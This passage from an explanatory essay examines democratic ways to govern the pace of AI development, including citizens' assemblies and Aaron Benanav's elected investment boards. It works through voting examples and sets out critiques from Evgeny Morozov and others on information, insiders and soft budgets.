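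The British method gives experts an especially large role, because they work before the public arrives. In a 2023 online discussion of *The Odyssean Process*, one reader worried that whoever controlled the expert modelling could neutralise the democratic part. The reader suggested letting the assembly oversee the modelling, or giving it models from several independent teams. Either would make it easier for citizens to notice when an important assumption reflected one expert's preferences. Either would also cost more and take longer, which would worsen the problem of speed.

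Funding creates a similar risk. If the labs pay for a global assembly, they can threaten to stop paying when they dislike its recommendations. If one government pays, rivals will suspect that it controls the result. A fund with many donors and a budget fixed for several years would be safer, because the assembly could finish its work even if a company or government withdrew its support.

### What happens if a lab ignores the assembly

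An assembly's recommendation can't stop a training run. In *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, the Odyssean Institute itself criticises advocates who treat democratic governance as a cure-all without clear mechanisms or authority. Landemore and Tang reply that a stag hunt needs assurance, not coercion. That is true if all the important players would rather pace AI development together. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma will still defect, and an assembly can't punish it.

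Landemore's global constitution would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have used for decades. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips or compute. This threat is most credible against countries that depend on others for those things, and much weaker against the United States, which has the leading labs and already restricts other countries' access to chips. Influence that builds gradually over decades would also be of little use against a danger that might arrive next year.

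Assemblies have had more effect when politicians were ready to act on their advice. In *Democracy without division*, a sceptical review of a book by Landemore, Rentoul (2026) accepts that Irish assemblies helped politicians overcome inertia on same-sex marriage and abortion, but sees Emmanuel Macron's use of an assembly in France as a failed attempt to get round opposition to fuel taxes. No government has yet promised to follow an assembly's decision on the pace of AI.

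A national government could give an assembly more force without waiting for a global agreement. *Guardrails for growth*, a British parliamentary committee's report from November 2026, lists what the country's AI rules lack, including a definition of acceptable risk, independent checks on safety claims, legal access to models and a power to stop dangerous development. An assembly could help define acceptable risk, but Parliament would have to create the legal powers. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation for a permanent British assembly on AI, which could revise the limits it set as models changed.

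Parliament could require a regulator to apply the assembly's risk limit unless MPs voted openly to overrule it. It could also let the assembly decide what share of a public AI fund goes to safety research, within a fixed total. Members who wanted more safety research would then have to accept less money for the fund's other uses, and the public could see in the next budget whether the government had followed the assembly's decision.

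## Elected investment boards in place of the capital market

City residents, grant panels and citizens' assemblies can divide only the money that others set aside for them. Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University, wants elected boards to take over investment from the capital market, meaning the shareholders, lenders and retained profits that now pay for new factories, hospitals and data centres. No country has tried this, so the evidence is mostly argument, plus the history of Soviet planning.

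In *Más allá del capitalismo—1*, the first of two essays for New Left Review, Benanav (2025) credits capitalism's pursuit of profit with making firms cut costs and invent new products, and notes that average real incomes in the richest countries have grown about twentyfold since the 1820s. But profit is a single criterion, and projects that mainly make work less exhausting, or protect people who aren't customers, usually don't meet it. The Soviet Union mostly replaced profit with output, another single criterion. Its managers hoarded scarce materials to meet impossible quotas, and many of their products were of poor quality.

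### Participatory planning and negotiated coordination

Socialists have answered Hayek's knowledge problem in several ways. In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short. Michael Albert, a political theorist, and the economist Robin Hahnel later designed a version called participatory planning, which involves the whole population. Workers' councils propose what they will make, and consumers' councils propose what they want. A facilitation board, which has no power to decide anything, announces estimated prices that include social costs such as pollution. If consumers ask for 120 units of computing and workers offer only 100, the board raises the estimated price and everybody revises their proposals, repeating the process until the totals match. The market socialist David Schweickart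 objects that people would have to predict their own consumption in absurd detail, including how much toilet paper they will use next year.

In Pat Devine's 1988 model of negotiated coordination, community and industry boards bring together the people an investment would affect, who negotiate until they reach a compromise on the plan. Benanav (2025), in *Más allá del capitalismo—2*, borrows heavily from Devine's boards but worries that an industry could stall until its board settled a dispute. Benanav's boards would vote instead, and the losers could try again in the next round. Ordinary markets would also continue, so a bakery could change its flour supplier without asking anyone. Firms would still set prices and respond to orders, which concedes a lot to Hayek. The boards would decide only how the economy's capacity grows or changes.

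### Credits and points

Benanav's economy would have two digital currencies. People would receive credits from a basic income and work, and spend them on things such as clothes, restaurants and holidays. Firms would use points to rent labour, land and equipment, and to buy from each other. Nobody could exchange one currency for the other.

When a customer pays a firm, the credits disappear, and the firm receives points according to its share of all consumer spending. Suppose the public has set aside 25 billion points for consumer goods, and 4 percent of consumer spending goes to one company's AI assistant. The company gets 1 billion points, and any it doesn't spend expire. If it can run the assistant for 800 million, it can spend the other 200 million on better service or a more pleasant workplace, but it can't pay those points out to owners or build a data centre with them. It can't use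 them to raise wages either, because professional bodies called Technical Associations pay the workers in credits.

A successful company therefore gets a bigger operating budget but no power to expand. Today, Anthropic can buy chips for its next model with its revenue and with money from investors who expect that revenue to grow. In Benanav's economy, it would have to propose the new chips to a board, and the points for them would come from a separate public pool. *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (Benanav 2025) gives 20 percent of society's resources as an example of the pool's size.

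The Soviet Union had a similar barrier between cash roubles, used for wages and shopping, and accounting roubles, used by state enterprises. According to Benanav, it broke down in the late 1980s, after reforms gave managers more freedom. Unpaid bills between enterprises piled up, and planners lost track of materials. Benanav expects software to enforce the separation better than Soviet officials did. Software could refuse to convert points into credits, but it could less easily stop a manager from ordering supplies from a friend's firm in return for a free holiday. A public record of every transaction in points would at least make such deals riskier.

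### How a board would decide

About twenty boards would each cover one sector, such as health care, energy, or communication and information. Workers, users, the wider community and technical experts would all have representatives, although the experts might only advise. Benanav describes three ways to elect the boards. Each sector's workers, consumers and communities could elect their own board, or political parties could compete for seats on all the boards at once. The third option gives each board two chambers, one from the sector that proposes plans and one from the general electorate that approves them. The choice of method would matter a lot for AI, because a board that answered only to AI workers and users would leave out most of the people who share the risk.

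In each round, a board would work roughly like this:

1. Firms submit proposals that set out the costs, the risks and the expected benefits to society.
2. The board's staff check the costs, and members drop any proposal that costs more and delivers less than another.
3. Members hear from experts and the public, argue about the remaining proposals and vote.
4. The proposals with the most votes receive points until the budget runs out.
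5. Committees chosen by lot later review what the projects achieved.

Members could start a veto against a proposal they thought harmful, and hold a run-off between proposals that couldn't both go ahead. Nobody would earn interest or dividends. The board would count costs in points but describe benefits directly, for example as cleaner air or fewer hours of work.

A public information system, the Data Matrix, would record environmental and social data and all spending, with individual purchases kept anonymous. Anyone could use it to forecast a decision's likely effects, such as how much electricity a new data centre would use, but the system would not make decisions. Its records could also show how much labs spend on safety.

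Temporary coordinating committees, perhaps up to three at a time, would handle changes that involve many sectors. Citizens' assemblies would compare possible plans, a referendum would choose one, and the committee would fund projects that fit it. Pacing AI would probably need a committee like this, because it affects chips, electricity and every industry that uses AI.

### A larger model, a safety laboratory or a hospital system

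Suppose the board for communication and information has 100 million points and receives four proposals. The members agree on a rating from 0 to 10 for how well each proposal would do on each of three social criteria.

| Proposal | Cost (million points) | Everyday usefulness | Protection from serious accidents | Patient care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger AI model | 90 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Safety laboratory | 60 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
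| AI system for hospitals | 50 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Rival system for hospitals | 55 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The rival hospital system costs more than the other hospital system and isn't better in any way, so the board can drop it without arguing about values. The board can afford only one of the three remaining options.

Benanav doesn't want boards to reduce proposals to a single official score, but each member still has to weigh the criteria. Suppose each member weights one criterion at 60 percent and the others at 20 percent each, and adds 0.5 to their own score for a proposal for every 10 million points it leaves for other projects.

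| Member's main concern | Larger AI model | Safety laboratory | Hospital system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday usefulness | 6.9 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Protection from accidents | 3.7 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Patient care | 4.9 | 4.8 | 9.1 |

Each kind of member prefers a different project, although they all agree on the facts. Members who care most about usefulness would switch to the cheaper hospital system if they valued leftover money at more than 0.55 per 10 million points.

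The voting rule could also change the result. Suppose 7 of the board's 20 members care most about usefulness, 7 about accidents and 6 about patients. The hospital system comes last in the first vote. In a run-off, the members who care most about patients narrowly prefer the larger model to the safety laboratory, so the model wins by 13 to 7. But the hospital system would have beaten either of them by 13 to 7 in a direct vote. Comparing every pair of projects would avoid this mistake, though Arrow's theorem means that no rule works well in every case. Benanav leaves the exact rules open, including how many votes a veto would need. If 7 were enough, the members most worried about accidents could block the model.

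An elected investment board wouldn't directly control how a lab used the chips it already had. Firms make their own operating decisions, so a lab could move compute from safety to capability research the day after the board's vote. Benanav would let boards set social standards for firms, which could include a minimum share of compute for safety, but that minimum would be as hard to enforce as one set by law.

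### Can a board judge a technology that changes people's values?

Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, doubts that anyone can settle ratings like these before people use the technology. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he argues that people discover what generative AI is for by using it, and that using it changes what they want. A board would therefore judge AI by values that AI had helped to form. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, and product teams and millions of users are working out what it means for authorship, teaching and intimacy without waiting for an assembly.

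In the example, patients might come to prefer the hospital system's patience to a nurse's company, or they might realize how much they missed the nurses. The rating of 9 for patient care could then be wrong even if the system did everything its makers had promised. Morozov thinks better procedures can't solve this, because voters can't judge from outside the process that is changing them. He proposes instead giving cities, cooperatives and political movements real resources to try many kinds of AI and to change or abandon the ones that don't work.

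Benanav replies in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that AI isn't special in changing what people value. Having a child or moving to another country does too, and people still have to decide whether to do it. The boards would choose between projects without fixing a list of values in advance. Members could support the same project for different reasons, and everyone could revise their priorities after seeing the results.

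Firms could also experiment without a board's permission. A school could try existing AI tools on its ordinary budget, and would need a board only for a much larger project, such as a new system for a whole district. If that system cost 20 to 30 million points out of an education budget of 100 million, other projects would have to wait. Benanav's strongest point is that Morozov doesn't say who would make that choice.

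The reply also describes AI agents as repeatedly announced but not delivered, which is out of date now that Claude leads some of Anthropic's research. The argument about scarcity doesn't depend on that description. If anything, more capable AI makes compute more valuable and competition for it harder to settle.

Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, answers that the complaint was about alienation, not about boards slowing innovation. By the time a value has passed from public debate to a board, a firm and finally a user, it feels like somebody else's rule. Firms would also have to fit care and sustainability into a fixed budget or risk losing control of their own affairs. They would end up pursuing every value efficiently, so efficiency would still come first.

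Morozov also thinks that inventing new options matters more than choosing well among existing ones. He draws on the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who argued in 1991 that even an all-knowing, benevolent planner couldn't create ideas that nobody has had yet. They saw the freedom to try things as the main merit of a market. In Morozov's view, capitalism can offer that freedom as a way of life, while Benanav offers procedures without giving anyone a reason to fight for them.

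Morozov is probably right that a board's ratings of a new technology would be guesses, which is a good reason to fund several small trials before one large project. But small trials also cost money, and Morozov regards designing institutions to divide that money as mostly "a fool's errand". Neither side has a good answer for AI that could do irreversible harm, because both rely on people trying something, seeing what happens and changing course, which doesn't work if the first failure is a catastrophe. Benanav's veto could help, but only if enough members recognised the danger beforehand.

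### What boards could learn, and what they would lose

Discussion could bring out facts that prices don't reflect. A nurse on the board might know that the hospital's new software would add an hour of typing to every shift, which managers could easily overlook when buying it. In a reply in The Ideas Letter, Benanav argues that workers often see how to make their jobs better or less polluting, but firms reject these ideas as unprofitable before anyone tests them.

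Prices also give limited information about what other firms plan to build. A power company may not want to build generating capacity for data centres that nobody has ordered, while an AI lab won't order them until it has the power. If both had to publish their proposals, each could see what the other was waiting for. Benanav also proposes a committee that could fund both projects so that they start together.

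However, boards would not have profit as a common scale for comparing projects. An investor can compare a larger AI model with a hospital system by estimating the profit from each. Board members who back a bad project could lose their seat but not their own money. A single rich investor can also fund an idea that everyone else considers absurd, while a board would fund it only if enough members voted for it. Benanav would reserve some points for new firms, which would help, but the same board members would choose among those firms.

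How much information boards would lose without a capital market depends on the project. Customers would still spend their credits on the AI assistants they liked, so boards would know which existing products were popular. But boards would no longer see investors' bets on products that don't exist yet, and that loss would probably be greatest for a project like the larger model. They would lose much less for the safety laboratory, because its research would largely be a public good. A board might well fund such a laboratory better than investors do, and the board's reviewers could later check whether other labs used the research.

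### Meetings, insiders and soft budgets

Morozov repeats a complaint attributed to Oscar Wilde, that socialism takes up too many evenings. Benanav's system might not take up many of most people's evenings, because they would elect representatives. Inside firms, Benanav would require meetings only for irreversible decisions, serious risks and work that involves several teams.

Board members would be much busier. If a board received 800 proposals, about as many as the Alignment Project did, and a member spent two hours reading each one, the reading would take 1,600 hours, or most of a working year, before the first meeting. Twenty boards with 50 full-time members each would employ only 1,000 people, which a country could easily afford. But the members would depend heavily on their staff to tell them which proposals deserved attention.

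Those staff would have a lot of influence without being elected, and the technical experts could have even more. Many of an AI board's experts would probably have worked at the labs, and curiosity or pride might make them want to see the larger model built, even if they couldn't profit from it. Benanav also expects firms with a good record to get money more easily, which is sensible but favours established firms.

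Benanav proposes several safeguards against this. Proposals would be public, voters could remove representatives, and everyone would get an equal budget to give to political and cultural groups. Without private fortunes, lobbying would be much weaker. But members could still trade votes, with one group supporting another's wasteful project in return for support for its own.

Boards might also find it hard to refuse more funding to a project they had already started. The economist János Kornai called a firm's budget soft when the firm could expect a rescue if it overspent. Suppose the safety laboratory spends its 60 million points and then needs another 30 million to finish. If the finished laboratory is worth 50 million to the board and an unfinished one nothing, the board should grant the extra 30 million, although it would never have agreed to 90 million at the start. A firm that expects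 this has a reason to ask for too little at first.

Benanav thinks Kornai misunderstood what went wrong in socialist economies, and credits aggressive industrial policy with the rapid growth of Soviet industry between the 1930s and the 1950s. The design would deliberately soften budgets for investment in national priorities but keep operating budgets firm. An outside administrator would take over a firm that persistently failed to stay within its operating budget. This should control a bakery's running costs, but it wouldn't solve the laboratory's problem, because the extra 30 million is investment. Private investors also sometimes keep paying for a failing project, but they eventually run out of money, whereas a board gets a new budget every year. Expiring points would also cause some waste, because a firm with points left at the end of a period might as well spend them on something of little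 use.

### Competition from countries that keep capital markets

If only one country adopted this system, it would still have to buy chips abroad. Foreign suppliers wouldn't accept points, so the country would need foreign currency, and whoever rationed that currency would have power over the boards. Some AI researchers would probably leave for countries where they could own shares in a lab.

*Beyond capitalism* (Benanav, 2026) proposes replacing capitalism through a sequence of reforms, so that the economy doesn't collapse during the transition. Benanav expects that the threat of capital flight would no longer limit democratic decisions. That may be true once the system is in place, but gradual reform would give investors years of warning, and they could move their money before the government finished building it.

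Foreign competition could also change the boards' decisions. If the board in the example chose the hospital system, a foreign lab might build the larger model anyway. The country would still face much of the risk but have less influence over how the lab used the model. Members who understood this might vote for a domestic model even if they preferred that nobody build one.

A government could avoid most of these problems by keeping the capital market as it is and giving an elected board a public AI fund to divide. It would soon find out how much time the members needed and whether insiders dominated them. But it wouldn't learn whether firms behave differently when they can't invest their earnings, because the labs could still invest theirs.
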